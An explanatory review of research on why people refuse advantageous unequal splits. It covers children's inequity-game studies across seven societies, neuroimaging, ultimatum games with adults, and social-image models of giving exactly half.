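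A slump indicates that a child feels worse, but the emotion could be guilt, shame or sympathy. Gerdemann and colleagues note that people can feel sympathy without having caused any harm. Every child in the experiment had assigned the boxes, so there were no bystanders to compare them with. The change with age was also less clear in a more complex analysis, although that analysis had less power to detect it.

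At the end, the experimenter openly offered each child another 4–1 split to accept or refuse. Among those who played with a peer, 42 per cent of the eight- to ten-year-olds refused, compared with 7 per cent of the six- and seven-year-olds and 14 per cent of the youngest group. The older children who slumped more were no more likely to refuse, and neither were children who reported feeling worse about the unequal rounds. Both should have refused more often if guilt caused the refusals. Among the younger children, those who had stood taller after getting more were more likely to refuse, the opposite of what we would expect if they refused out of guilt.

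Some refusals seem unrelated to a victim, since 25 per cent of the oldest children refused even when the other sticker would only go back into the container. The difference in refusals between playing with a peer and playing with the container was not statistically clear. Confusion may explain part of this, as about three in ten of the oldest children could not at first say what would happen to the container's stickers.

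Each child made only one such choice, and only about 32 children in each age group played with a peer, so the experiment could have missed a modest link between how children felt and whether they refused. Gerdemann and colleagues suggest that a child may have to foresee feeling bad before the feeling can affect her choice, and children learn to anticipate emotions later than they begin to show them. Children may also refuse partly to look fair to the peer. Still, more than half of the oldest children took the four stickers, even though children that age tended to slump when they came out ahead of a peer.

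### What brain studies can separate

If being ahead causes guilt and being behind causes envy, the two situations might involve different parts of the brain. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2018) looked for such a difference in *Distinguishing neural correlates of context-dependent advantageous- and disadvantageous-inequity aversion* by making people feel guilty just before they divided money. In some rounds the participant estimated the number of dots on a screen, and in others an anonymous partner did. A wrong estimate by either gave the partner a 50 per cent chance of receiving a painful stimulus. The participant then divided money between the two of them, having been told that the partner did not know about the money and could not see how it was divided.

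When participants' mistakes had hurt their partner, they became more averse to having more money than the partner and less averse to having less. These changes were smaller or absent when the partner's own mistake had caused the pain and when the participant's mistake had hurt nobody, so neither sympathy nor annoyance at a wrong answer can fully explain them. The pattern held in three experiments. Guilt can evidently make people more reluctant to have more than their victim, even when the victim will never learn of their restraint. But these participants felt guilty about causing pain and could use the money to make up for it. People who have more through luck alone may not feel such guilt.

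In the third experiment, Gao and colleagues scanned the brains of 26 people as they chose. Guilt changed how the front of the left insula, a fold deep in the side of the brain, responded to being ahead, along with two prefrontal areas that researchers associate with self-control and thinking about other minds. It also changed how a region towards the back of the insula responded to being behind. Compared with a database of earlier scans, the pattern for being ahead matched studies of social thinking, and the pattern for being behind matched studies of pain and bodily sensation. In Nihonsugi and colleagues' trust game, disappointing a partner went with activity in the prefrontal cortex, and inequality went with activity in the ventral striatum, an area involved in reward. Their measure of inequality combined being ahead with being behind, though, so the result does not show how the brain responds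 to an advantage.

Other scans show much more overlap between responses to having more and having less. Güroğlu, Will and Crone (2014), in *Neural Correlates of Advantageous and Disadvantageous Inequity in Sharing Decisions*, found that choosing an unequal split went with activity in the same three regions, including the front of the insula, whoever came out ahead. Yu, Calder and Mobbs, in *Overlapping and distinct representations of advantageous and disadvantageous inequality*, found that both kinds of inequality activated the insula and two other regions. Gao and colleagues object that in many such experiments a larger advantage also means more money for the participant, so the scans may partly reflect the money. *Interactive effects of OXTR and GAD1 on envy-associated behaviors and neural responses* (2019) reports that activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, was related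 to how strongly people's choices reflected envy, but reports no activity related to the corresponding measure of guilt.

Unlike brain scans, experiments that stimulate the brain can test causes. In *Augmentation of frontoparietal gamma-band phase coupling enhances human altruistic behavior*, Hu, Moisa and Ruff (2026) applied weak alternating currents to synchronise activity in frontal and parietal areas. People chose the more generous of two divisions 16 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent under sham stimulation, and the increase appeared only when they had less than their partner. Hu and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which stimulating parietal areas increased giving only when people had more than their partner. Generosity therefore seems to depend on partly different processes in the two situations.

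None of this shows that the feeling is guilt. The brain areas used to think about other minds would be active whether people were imagining a victim's disappointment or wondering what others thought of them. The insula responds to many things that stand out, pleasant or unpleasant.

### Respect between equals

Engelmann and Tomasello (2019), in *Children's Sense of Fairness as Equal Respect*, offer a possible reason why a child would refuse a 4–1 split even though the other child loses a sweet as a result. They argue that children care less about the sweets than about how people treat one another. Taking four and leaving one treats the other child as less deserving, so refusing keeps the two on equal terms even though both get nothing. They similarly see guilt as the realisation that one has damaged a relationship, rather than as a reaction to breaking a general rule.

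Proponents of this view cite experiments in which children react differently to the same division depending on how it came about. In one, a partner either gave a child five items from a pile of ten or took five from the child's pile of ten. Both ended up with five either way, but three- and five-year-olds later gave more back to the partner who had given. In other experiments, children aged five and over accepted the smaller share when a fair spinning wheel had decided it, but overrode the result when the wheel was biased. Children who simply disliked unequal shares would have objected to the fair wheel as well.

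The children in the Boston parks seem to contradict this, since they refused unequal offers just as often when a card draw determined them. But the cards in any one game could favour only one of the two children, so the draw was random but didn't give them equal chances. A child who cared about equal treatment still had reason to object.

Most of this evidence concerns children who get less. For children who get more, Engelmann and Tomasello rely on experiments in which two children have to work together to pull in rewards. Even three-year-olds then object to getting more than their partner, five years earlier than children do when an adult gives them sweets. They either reject the unequal division or accept it and then share. They don't equalize the rewards in the same way when they find them already waiting or work for them separately. Engelmann and Tomasello argue that working together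 teaches children to see a partner as an equal who is owed the same. But both children have also earned the reward, so a three-year-old who shares may simply be giving her partner what the partner worked for.

### Guilt over a group's advantages

People can have an advantage because of the group they belong to, even if they never decided how anything was divided or met anyone who lost by it. Some campaigners and trainers try to make members of better-off groups aware of such advantages. Researchers have tested the effect by describing the same inequality to participants in two ways, for example as the rich having more than the poor or as the poor having less than the rich.

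Malapally, Methner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 71 of these experiments, with about 20,000 participants, in *Framing Inequality as Advantage versus Disadvantage*. Describing an inequality as their own group's advantage sometimes made people feel collective guilt, but several later experiments failed to reproduce the effect. Malapally and colleagues suggest that guilt may appear only when people think the inequality is large or illegitimate. They also report that some people feel proud of an advantage they consider legitimate, and that telling people about their privileges can lead them to deny having any.

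The experiments varied too much for the reviewers to calculate an average effect, and more than four-fifths of them took place in the United States or Germany. Few measured what people did rather than what they said they felt or intended. There was some evidence that describing the other group's disadvantage increased support for taking part in collective action against inequality more than describing one's own advantage did. Merely knowing that one has more seems to produce guilt only weakly and unreliably when no particular person has lost out.

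### Who counts as a victim

If guilt toward a person restrains people, they must first notice that person, and they can avoid finding out about her. *Common thought patterns reflect generosity, fairness, and social context* (Bas, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied how noticeable the other person was. In the study, 320 adults chose repeatedly between ten dollars each and some other division of money with a partner. They saw a distressed face, saw a neutral face or could not identify the partner. The average guilt coefficient was 0.42 toward distressed partners and 0.37 toward unidentifiable ones. The difference was statistically clear but small, and nearly nine-tenths of the aversion remained without a face to look at. Either people feel guilty toward someone they know almost nothing about, or most of what the coefficient measures isn't guilt toward a person.

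The other person must also count as a peer. Engelmann and Tomasello report that young children share equally with a partner who helped to get the reward but give nothing to a free rider. The children do this because they don't think the free rider deserves a share. An adult who thought the same of the people beneath her could have far more than they did without feeling she had wronged them.

Guilt aversion also depends on what the other person expects. If player A in the trust game thought there was only a 20 per cent chance that B would cooperate, B's defecting would leave her 112 yen short of her expectation. B would then need a γ above 2.3 to cooperate, four times the threshold if she were 80 per cent sure of him. By the same calculation, someone with power over people who are used to getting very little could keep almost everything without letting them down.

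## The view that refusing an advantage is a learned local rule

People's willingness to refuse an advantage may depend partly on where they grow up, as their expectations of one another do. A child may turn down the larger share because people around her treat equal sharing as a rule and she has made it her own. She may well feel bad when she breaks the rule, but she would not if she had grown up among people without it. If this view is right, refusals should appear fairly late in childhood and only in some communities, and adults should be able to learn this behavior from other people.

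### When children begin to refuse

Blake and McAuliffe tested 178 pairs of children in Boston parks. One child in each pair, the decider, could accept or refuse each split. Some deciders were offered unequal splits that gave them more than the other child, and the rest were offered ones that gave them less. The table shows how many deciders at each age refused the unequal offers more often than the equal ones.

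| Age | Refused to get less (1–4) | Refused to get more (4–1) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 of 22 | 0 of 21 |
| 5 | 15 of 21 | 4 of 21 |
| 6 | 12 of 15 | 6 of 17 |
| 7 | 14 of 14 | 8 of 20 |
| 8 | 13 of 14 | 10 of 13 |

Children begin to refuse the smaller share at about four and the larger share at about eight. Refusals of the larger share rise over several years, although Blake and McAuliffe describe the change at eight as sudden.

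Temptation doesn't seem to explain why four- to six-year-olds accept having more than another child. Blake and McAuliffe checked whether these children disliked the advantage but couldn't resist four sweets, using practice rounds in which the decider could take one sweet while the other child got nothing. Four- to six-year-olds took it as readily as they accepted an equal split, even though many children of that age gave up a sweet to stop someone else from getting four. They also accepted 4–1 offers without hesitating, which doesn't look like a struggle with temptation. Seven-year-olds refused the single sweet more often than an equal split but usually took the four sweets, so they may have found the larger amount harder to refuse.

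Blake and McAuliffe suggest that eight-year-olds have begun to generalize a rule that younger children apply only when they would get less than someone else. They also suspect that evolution has made it easier to learn to refuse a smaller share than a larger one, because a rival's gain can put one at a disadvantage.

The late start of refusals is weak evidence that they are learned, since puberty also starts late and is not learned. Longer experience also doesn't always lead people to refuse an advantage. *The role of social motivation in sharing and fairness* reports on people with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that tends to make people unusually sociable. They did not refuse an advantage more often than an equal split, and the older ones were no more likely to refuse than the younger ones.

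### Seven societies

Comparing children from different communities is a better test. In *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015) used the machine from the Boston parks in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal and Uganda, and again in Boston. They tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15, matching each decider with a child of the same sex and a similar age. As before, some deciders could refuse a 4–1 split (437 pairs) and the others could refuse a 1–4 split (429 pairs).

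Children in all seven places came to refuse the smaller share, by the age of four to six in the United States and Canada but only by about ten in the Mexican village. Children came to refuse the larger share in only three places, the United States, Canada and Uganda, and did so several years later than they refused the smaller share. In India, Mexico, Peru and Senegal, children did not refuse 4–1 splits in their favor more often than equal ones at any age tested.

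The treats differed from place to place, but this does not seem to explain the result. Children in the same society responded in much the same way to more and less valuable treats. Where children would not give up treats to avoid having more, they still gave up the same treats to avoid having less.

One explanation Blake and colleagues offer is that Western societies tend to promote and enforce equal sharing, so children there may absorb the rule earlier. Western influence could also explain why Ugandan children refuse the larger share, because the schools where the researchers recruited them had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers. A test would be whether children in otherwise similar Ugandan communities without such schools accept the larger share. Blake and colleagues leave open the possibility that Ugandan children refuse for reasons unconnected with the West.

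Trade is another proposed explanation. In earlier research, adults in societies where people buy and sell more with strangers tended to divide money more equally, and children might learn this from them. The results from the seven communities fit this explanation poorly. Children in Dakar, the Senegalese site, did not refuse an advantage, even though the city's roughly three million people live largely by trade, services, labour and fishing. The Ugandan children did refuse, though they came from villages of about 500 people where most adults grow much of their own food.

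The remaining explanation is reputation. Western parents encourage independence, which may lead children to worry earlier about their standing among other children. A child who refuses four sweets would then be trying to earn their good opinion. The rule would still be local, but it would govern how children present themselves rather than what they want.

Seven communities are too few to choose between these explanations, because the three where children refused an advantage differ from the other four in many other ways. Each country was represented by one community or a few neighbouring villages, and none of the communities lived by foraging or herding. Blake and colleagues also warn that children who accept an advantage may grow into adults who refuse it. Their results show that children in some places don't regularly refuse an advantage, but not that any society lacks such refusals altogether.

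### Looking for reluctance behind the choices

Counting refusals would not show whether a child took the larger share reluctantly. Amir, Melnikoff and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Signatures of Inequity Aversion in Children Across Seven Societies*, used videos of the same experiment to time how long each child took to pull a handle. They analysed both the choices and the times with a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence for one option or the other.

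The model has four parts. The drift rate, v, is the direction and strength of the child's preference, positive for accepting and negative for refusing. The threshold, a, is how much evidence she needs before she acts. The starting point is any leaning she has before she considers the offer, and the last part is the time she spends looking at the trays and moving her hand. If she starts with no leaning, and the random noise in the evidence has a standard size of 1, the probability that she accepts is

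P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−va)).

Suppose two children both have a drift rate of −0.5, a mild preference for refusing. The hasty child, with a threshold of 1, refuses 62 per cent of the time, while the careful child, with a threshold of 3, refuses 82 per cent, even though their preferences are the same. Response times can distinguish a difference in preference from a difference in caution, because changing the drift rate and changing the threshold affect the whole spread of times differently.

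Amir and colleagues found that thresholds differed between countries, with American children needing the least evidence to decide and Canadian and Senegalese children needing the most. But differences in preference accounted for most of the variation in refusals. They measured preference by subtracting each group's drift rate for equal offers from its drift rate for 4–1 offers, so a negative result meant that children preferred equality to being ahead.

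| Community | Pairs in the original study | Refused an advantage | Model found a preference for equality over being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, United States | 207 | yes | at 10–12 |
| Antigonish, Canada | 96 | yes | at 10–12 |
| Villages near Fort Portal, Uganda | 114 | yes | at 7–9 only |
| Villages in Andhra Pradesh, India | 104 | no | no |
| Maya village, Mexico | 68 | no | no |
| Villages around San Pedro de Saño, Peru | 149 | no | no |
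| Dakar, Senegal | 128 | no | no |

The model therefore showed no hidden reluctance in the four places where children took the larger share. This counts against the idea that children everywhere dislike being ahead and only some of them act on it. It doesn't rule the idea out, because the drift rate measures a child's overall preference. Four sweets are more attractive than one, which should raise the drift rate for 4–1 offers, while discomfort at being ahead should lower it. If the two effects were about equal, the model would show no difference between the offers even for a child who felt some discomfort.

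The Ugandan result is also less secure than the original study suggested, because the preference appeared in children aged seven to nine but not clearly in those aged ten to twelve. Amir and colleagues reanalysed old data, so their agreement with Blake and colleagues is not a replication.

### Adults who refuse generous offers

Experiments with adults show that people outside the West sometimes refuse an advantage. Henrich and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, organised ultimatum games in 15 small-scale societies. Players were anonymous and played once, for stakes of at least a day's local wages. In some societies people accepted nearly every offer. The Tsimane of Bolivia, for example, accepted all 70, although almost half were for 30 per cent of the money or less.

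The Au and Gnau, neighbouring peoples in Papua New Guinea who forage and keep small gardens, behaved differently. Au responders refused 8 of 30 offers and Gnau responders refused 10 of 25, and they refused offers above half about as often as offers below half. This is stronger evidence than the children's refusals in one respect, because the stake was about one and a half days' wages. But there were only 18 refusals, and at least four were of offers of a fifth or less, so they refused few generous offers.

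Chinese students refused generous offers too. In *Why People Reject Advantageous Offers*, Hennig-Schmidt, Li and Yang (2004) had students at Sichuan University play the ultimatum game in teams of three. One team proposed a division of 20 tokens, and the other had to say, for every possible offer from 0 to 20, whether it would accept. The researchers filmed the discussions, and two people independently classified the reasons the teams gave.

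In the version published in 2008, 53 per cent of the 36 responding teams accepted some offers but refused higher ones. The most common reason was concern for the other team. Some teams had moral or emotional objections, and others followed their own decision rules or disliked particular numbers. Some didn't expect a high offer, so they thought they would lose nothing by refusing one. In two-thirds of the sessions, refusing still left the teams unequal, because the proposers received eight tokens and the responders received two or none. Individual students who played unfilmed refused high offers in the same way, so the behaviour didn't depend on the camera or the team.

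Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues also list similar refusals elsewhere. Of 355 members of a Dutch survey panel, 41 per cent accepted some offers but refused higher ones. In Tatarstan and Sakha, two regions of Russia, 56 per cent of responders did the same. Among 1,035 readers of a German newspaper, 9 per cent refused both low and high offers. The Chinese teams' discussions show that many had reasons for turning down more than half, although some economists have assumed that people who do so misunderstand the game. Most of these people were answering questions about offers they might never receive, though, whereas the Au and Gnau gave up money that someone had actually offered them.

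### Does a large gift create a debt?

Anthropologists usually explain the Au and Gnau refusals by local customs of giving. *A Fair Share of the Pie*, in Science News, reports that both peoples give food and other gifts generously to their neighbours. In many Melanesian societies, accepting even an unrequested gift obliges the recipient to repay it when the giver asks, and a person with unpaid debts loses standing. Someone who turns down 70 per cent of the money may therefore be avoiding an obligation, and need not feel guilty about having more.

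The game could not create a literal debt, because anonymous players who met only once could not come back for repayment. The explanation has to be that people brought a habit from daily life into the game, which is plausible but harder to test. It also does not explain why the Au and Gnau refused low offers, since a small gift creates only a small debt. Those refusals would require a second motive, such as anger at a stingy proposer.

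A dislike of inequality can explain why people refuse offers both below and above half, but someone who refuses 70 per cent would need an extreme guilt coefficient, above 1.75. A debt explanation doesn't need such a coefficient, because the recipient is weighing the money against what she may have to give back.

But debt is a poor general explanation. Dutch survey panellists do not share Melanesian customs, and debt was not among the main reasons the Chinese teams gave. It also cannot explain the children's refusals, because the other child gave the decider nothing. A lottery could show whether debt explains the refusals among the Au and Gnau. If the lottery, rather than another player, set a 30–70 split, there would be no giver to repay, and people who were avoiding a debt should take the 70.

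The difference matters for restraint because someone who refuses gifts to avoid owing anything may still take as much as she can in ways that create no debt of gratitude, such as seizing a neighbour's land.

### Teaching adults to refuse

If people learn the rule from others, it should be possible to teach it to adults who don't follow it. Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2025), in *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught*, tested this in two online experiments, each with 200 American adults.

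Participants first answered ultimatum offers for themselves, with five offers of each size, ranging from 10 to 90 per cent of the money. As usual, people often refused low offers and seldom refused high ones. They then answered offers on behalf of another person, called the Teacher, and learned after each decision what the Teacher would have preferred. Half of the participants had a Teacher who wanted to refuse low offers but accept high ones, and the other half had a Teacher who usually wanted to refuse both. Finally, participants answered offers for themselves again. The Teacher and the other players were fictitious, but excluding the participants who doubted that the Teacher was real did not change the results.

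The Teacher who disliked having more had a modest effect. Participants with this Teacher increased their refusals of 70 per cent offers by 10 percentage points more than participants with the other Teacher did, and their refusals of 90 per cent offers by 15 points more. Each participant answered only five offers of each size, so this is less than one extra refusal per person at each size. Their ratings of how fair the high offers were, on a scale from 1 to 7, also fell by about one point relative to the other group's.

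In the second experiment, participants got no feedback on the most extreme offers. After learning about 70 per cent offers, those whose Teacher disliked having more still differed from the other group by 12 percentage points in how often they themselves refused 90 per cent offers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people work out what the Teacher cares about rather than memorising an answer for each offer. The Fehr–Schmidt formula also implies that refusal extends to more unequal offers. Anyone with a guilt coefficient above 1.75, high enough to refuse a 30–70 split, must also refuse a 10–90 split, which requires a coefficient above only 90/80, or 1.125.

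Zhang and colleagues built this idea into a model in which the learner estimates the Teacher's guilt and envy coefficients and updates the estimates after each answer. This model fitted the choices better than models in which people learn about each offer separately. To make refusals possible, they let the guilt coefficient go as high as 10. Fehr and Schmidt kept it below 1, though the two scales differ somewhat.

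Reviewers were not fully convinced by Zhang and colleagues' article, and one pointed out in comments published with it in eLife that no group went without a Teacher. A difference between the two groups could therefore arise because one Teacher taught people to refuse or because the other taught them to accept. In the second experiment, people seem mainly to have learned to accept, since refusals of 90 per cent offers fell after the Teacher who accepted them and did not rise significantly after the Teacher who refused them. The first experiment supports the researchers' claim better, because refusals of high offers changed only in the group whose Teacher refused them.

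The same reviewer suggested that people might treat similar offers alike without thinking about the Teacher's preferences. In reply, Zhang and colleagues built a model that works this way. It reproduced the learning curves reasonably well but scored worse once they allowed for its extra complexity. The journal rated the evidence "incomplete", its term for evidence that only partly supports the main claims.

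Participants also made their final choices right after dozens of rounds of correction, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Nobody tested them a week later. Ross Otto, one of the researchers, told McGill University that the experiments suggest a way to foster egalitarian norms through "a process of conformity". The experiments do show that another person's example can change what adults refuse and what they call fair, at least for a few minutes and when less than a dollar is at stake.

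### A new feeling or permission to act on an old one

People may already have the feeling and learn only when to act on it. Infants seem to have some idea of equal sharing long before anyone could have taught them a rule. *The Altruism Prioritization Engine* cites research in which babies as young as four months expected people to distribute things equally. According to Amir and colleagues, most three-year-olds say that people should share equally. Engelmann and Tomasello pointed out that three-year-olds also object to getting more than a partner after the two have worked together. On this view, eight-year-olds in Boston have learned to apply a feeling they already had to sweets handed out by an adult.

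But knowing that shares should be equal is different from feeling bad about having more. Infants in such experiments watch other people receive things and have nothing to lose. Blake and McAuliffe describe an experiment in which three- to five-year-olds received more stickers than another child and reacted happily. The Leipzig children's shift from standing taller to slumping also suggests that the feeling changes with age, along with the behaviour.

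Children in different societies may also share a rule against selfishness without applying it to their own good luck. *Across six societies children engage in costly third-party punishment of unfair sharing* (McAuliffe, Bangayan and colleagues, 2025) tested 535 children aged 5 to 15 in Canada, India, Peru, Uganda, the United States and Vanuatu. The children could punish an absent child for how that child had shared with another. In every society they punished selfish sharing more than equal sharing, sometimes giving up their own rewards to do so. India and Peru are among the countries where children had not refused an advantage for themselves. Children there evidently disapprove of selfish sharing, but they may not consider it selfish to accept a split that an adult has set.

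Hurrying children gives another hint about whether they refuse an advantage because of a feeling or by working out what a rule requires. If they had to remember the rule and then overcome their wish for sweets, time pressure should make them refuse less often. *Time pressure increases children's aversion to advantageous inequity* reports that children aged four to ten in rural Canada refused more often when hurried. Their refusal seems to be more of a quick reaction than a calculation. The reaction could still be learned, since people also follow well-practised rules without thinking, such as the grammar of their own language.

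Researchers could separate the two possibilities by measuring posture, or another sign of feeling, in places where children accept the larger share. If ten-year-olds in Dakar slumped after getting more, they would have the feeling without the rule for acting on it, whereas standing tall would mean they lacked the feeling. So far, most of the evidence of discomfort comes from Western children, and response times from elsewhere show no clear sign of it.

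### If the rule is learned

If refusing an advantage is a learned rule, some people may never learn it. Someone who grew up where people accept whatever share they are given might not object to having more, and would then need another reason to hold back. People can also lose the rule. In Zhang and colleagues' second experiment, participants became less willing to refuse an advantage after dealing with someone who always wanted the larger share. A person who rises into a circle where everyone takes as much as possible may change in the same way.

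Teaching might establish the rule where it is missing, and examples from other people seem to work even on adults. It is much less certain how widely people apply such lessons. Participants who learned about 70 per cent offers applied the lesson to 90 per cent offers in the same game a few minutes later. None of these experiments tested whether people would apply a rule about sweets or small change to land, rank or authority over other people.

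## The view that people refuse an advantage in order to look fair

A child may follow the local rule about sharing because people approve of those who do. On this account, she turns down four sweets to look fair to others or to herself. She may not mind having more than the other child.

Children in Boston begin to refuse the larger share at about eight, which fits the view that they do it to look fair. *Children Develop a Veil of Fairness* (Shaw, Montinari and colleagues, 2012) cites research in which children of eight or nine understand how people form impressions and adjust their behaviour to make a good one. But children change in many other ways at that age, so the timing is only weak evidence.

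A wish to look fair would also make refusing less of a sacrifice than it seems. With the average guilt coefficient (β) of about 0.33, a child who refuses a 4–1 split loses the equivalent of three sweets. She will refuse if other people's approval is worth more than that to her, even without the β above 4/3 that the Fehr–Schmidt formula otherwise requires. Refusing is also convincing evidence of fairness, because a fair-minded person loses less by it. Someone with a β of 0.6 loses the equivalent of 2.2 sweets, while a selfish person loses all four.

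### Why people give exactly half

In the dictator game, 20 to 30 per cent of people typically give away exactly half of the money, while few give more or slightly less. Andreoni and Bernheim (2009) argue in *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm* that a concern for fairness can't explain this pattern by itself. If discomfort grows smoothly as a split becomes less equal, a tiny departure from equality causes almost none, so even a very fair-minded person should keep a little more than half. The Fehr–Schmidt formula avoids this problem because its penalty applies at the full rate from the first dollar, but it can't account for gifts between nothing and half.

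Andreoni and Bernheim therefore assume that people also like others to see them as fair. A dictator's satisfaction is

U(x, m, t) = F(1 − x, m) + t · G(x − ½).

Here x is the share she gives away and 1 − x is the share she keeps. Her social image, m, is how fair other people judge her to be, and F rises with both her money and her image. G is highest at an equal split and falls as the split becomes less equal in either direction. How much she cares about fairness is t, which only she knows, but other people see x and use it to guess t.

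Suppose she is giving 30 per cent and considers giving 35. The increase costs money but makes the split more equal, which matters more to someone with a high t. Fair-minded people are therefore more willing to give more, so a larger gift improves the giver's image. Above half, the effect reverses. Giving 55 per cent instead of 50 makes the split less equal, which bothers fair-minded people most, so they can't use it to show that they are fairer than others. Those who want to distinguish themselves from less fair-minded people therefore all give exactly half. Nobody gives 49 per cent, because she would look less fair and save only a hundredth of the money.

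The model works only if some people care about fairness for its own sake, since an equal split would otherwise reveal nothing good about the giver. Andreoni and Bernheim therefore add the wish to look fair to the dislike of inequality, rather than replacing that dislike. They prove that as people care more about their image, more of them will share equally, unless everyone or no one already does.

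### When chance can take the blame

If people share equally to look fair, they should do so less often when others might attribute an unequal result to chance. Andreoni and Bernheim tested this at the University of Wisconsin–Madison with 59 pairs of students who had $20 to divide. At the end, everyone in the room learned who the dictators were and how much each recipient had received. In some games, however, chance could override the dictator's choice, and nobody else could tell whether it had.

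For 29 of the pairs, the recipient got either $1 or $19, with equal probability, when chance decided the split. When chance never decided, 69 per cent of these dictators shared equally and 3 per cent gave $1. When it decided three times out of four, 34 per cent of those who got to choose shared equally and 48 per cent gave $1. For the other 30 pairs, chance gave the recipient nothing or the whole $20, so $1 could only have come from the dictator, and none of those dictators ever gave it.

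With these choices, chance would produce about three-quarters of the $1 results in the last game, so a recipient who got a dollar had little reason to suspect the dictator. Yet some dictators didn't use this cover. Where chance could give only $1 or $19, between 10 and 17 per cent still kept all $20, which everyone could see was their own decision.

The third who went on sharing equally may still have been giving for show. Chance never produced an equal split, so a gift of $10 still proved that the dictator had chosen to be fair. Their giving is therefore not clear evidence of internal restraint. The experiment also concerns only gifts, which help the recipient, and doesn't test whether people would destroy an advantage to look good.

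### Seeming to favour someone

The psychologist Alex Shaw thinks people look unfair when they show favouritism. In *Beyond "to Share or Not to Share"*, Shaw (2013) argues that people share equally to signal that they are impartial. On this view, people are averse to partiality, so they avoid seeming to favour anyone, themselves included, but accept inequality when it doesn't suggest favouritism.

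Shaw and Olson (2014), in *Fairness as partiality aversion*, asked children aged five to eight what to do with an item that only one of two other children could have. The children preferred spinning a wheel that gave both recipients an equal chance to throwing the item away, which would have kept the recipients equal. When the only wheel available favoured one recipient, they preferred to throw the item away. Both wheels left one recipient with more, so the children were not simply avoiding unequal results.

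Shaw, Choshen-Hillel and Caruso (2016), in *The Development of Inequity Aversion*, applied the idea to children's own shares in three studies with 501 participants. Medical Xpress' *When and why do children give others the bigger piece* (2016) describes the procedure at a Chicago museum. The participating child and an absent child called Mark each received one eraser, and one was left over. In one experiment, the child could take the spare eraser or throw it away. Children aged four to six tended to take it, while those aged seven and eight preferred to throw it away. In another, the child could give it to Mark or throw it away. The younger children were more likely to throw it away, and the older ones to give it to Mark.

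The older children thus wasted an eraser to avoid being ahead but were willing to put themselves behind. A dislike of inequality that simply grows with age does not easily explain this. In the Fehr–Schmidt formula, a child who throws away the spare eraser must have a β above 1, and a child with any envy should prefer throwing it away to giving it to Mark.

Still, a child who disliked being ahead and enjoyed being generous could make both choices without thinking about how she looks. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk found that most adults in their study valued another person's gain even while they were behind. But generosity doesn't explain as well why the older children were no more willing than the younger ones to accept inequality that somebody else had created, since a purely generous child shouldn't care who made the decision.

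Adults behave in a similar way. Choshen-Hillel, Shaw and Caruso asked people to imagine that two equally deserving employees each had a $100 gift card and that a spare $50 card was about to expire. People tended to let the spare card go to waste when both employees were strangers. When they imagined being one of the employees, they tended to give the card to the other. The researchers also emailed past participants in laboratory studies and asked them to vote on a higher rate of pay for future participants, without mentioning that the vote was an experiment. People who had done the same study for less money were more willing to approve the higher rate than people who had done a different study.

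*Waste management*, which reports these experiments, concludes that people want to avoid appearing partial. But someone who sincerely objects to favouritism would make the same choices as someone who only fears being accused of it. Most of these results also fit Engelmann and Tomasello's idea that children want to treat one another as equals. The experiments are better evidence that people care how an inequality comes about than that they want to look fair.

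### Whether looking fair pays

If people refuse an advantage to improve their reputation, refusing should make a good impression. A study using a hypothetical case suggests that it does. Shaw and Choshen-Hillel (2017), in *It's not fair*, told 103 American adults about an imaginary alien species whose members get upset only when they are paid more than others for the same work, or only when they are paid less. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' average agreement that the aliens really care about fairness was 5.32 for aliens who minded getting more and 3.48 for aliens who minded getting less. The pattern was the same when the aliens gave up two dollars to prevent the inequality.

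Being thought fair is most useful if it attracts partners. Prétôt, Gonzalez and McAuliffe (2020), in *Children avoid inefficient but fair partners in a cooperative game*, tested whether refusing an advantage attracts them. They told 143 children aged six to nine in the Boston area how other children had responded in the Inequity Game. Each participant chose seven times between a child who had accepted a split and a child who had refused the same split. For some participants the split was 4–1 in favour of the child who accepted or refused it, and for the rest it was 1–4 or 1–1.

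The participants then played a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player could take one sweet for herself or send three to her partner. Two players got the most sweets between them if both sent, but each got more for herself by taking. A fair partner should be valuable in such a game, so Prétôt and colleagues expected the eight- and nine-year-olds to choose children who had refused an advantage.

Instead, participants overwhelmingly chose children who had accepted, whatever the split. Asked why, 68 per cent mentioned sweets and only 11 per cent mentioned fairness. Older participants appeared to choose children who had refused an advantage more often than younger ones did. But a statistical model without age and the type of split fitted the choices better, and older participants were no more likely to choose a child who had refused 4–1 than one who had refused an equal split. Participants also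 weren't more cooperative toward partners who had refused.

Their choice makes sense from the other player's point of view, since a refusal leaves that player with one sweet fewer. Prétôt and colleagues suggest that participants disliked waste, and that children who refuse an advantage may be wrong about what potential partners want. They also warn that the choice may not have felt real because the partners were absent. A partner who had chosen 2–2 over 4–2, they add, might have been more popular than one who threw away five sweets.

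Adults seek out fair partners when being fair means giving. Raihani and Barclay (2016), in *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, found that adults preferred a poor partner who shared fairly to a rich one who was stingy, especially when the partners' wealth was likely to change. People who destroy money by rejecting unfair offers seem to be less attractive partners. In *Why we don’t always punish*, adults choosing a partner for a game of trust picked them only 11 per cent of the time, the lowest rate of any group. But those people had refused offers that gave them less than the other player, and observers may read that as spite.

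So there is only weak evidence that refusing a 4–1 split benefits the refuser. People may regard the refuser as fair and still choose to play with someone else. Children could still be refusing for the sake of their reputation, because they may be trying to impress the experimenter or their parents, or may misjudge their audience. But anyone who claims that children refuse in order to win partners has to explain why potential partners avoid children who refuse.

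### Why the feeling exists and what people want

The claim that people are fair for the sake of their reputation can be about why fairness evolved or about what people have in mind when they choose. In *A mutualistic approach to morality*, Baumard, André and Sperber (2013) distinguish how morality helped humans survive and reproduce from how moral judgment works in the mind. They argue that fairness evolved because people chose fair partners. Even if they are right, a person today may refuse an advantage only because having it feels wrong, just as people enjoy cake without thinking about the energy that sugar gave their ancestors.

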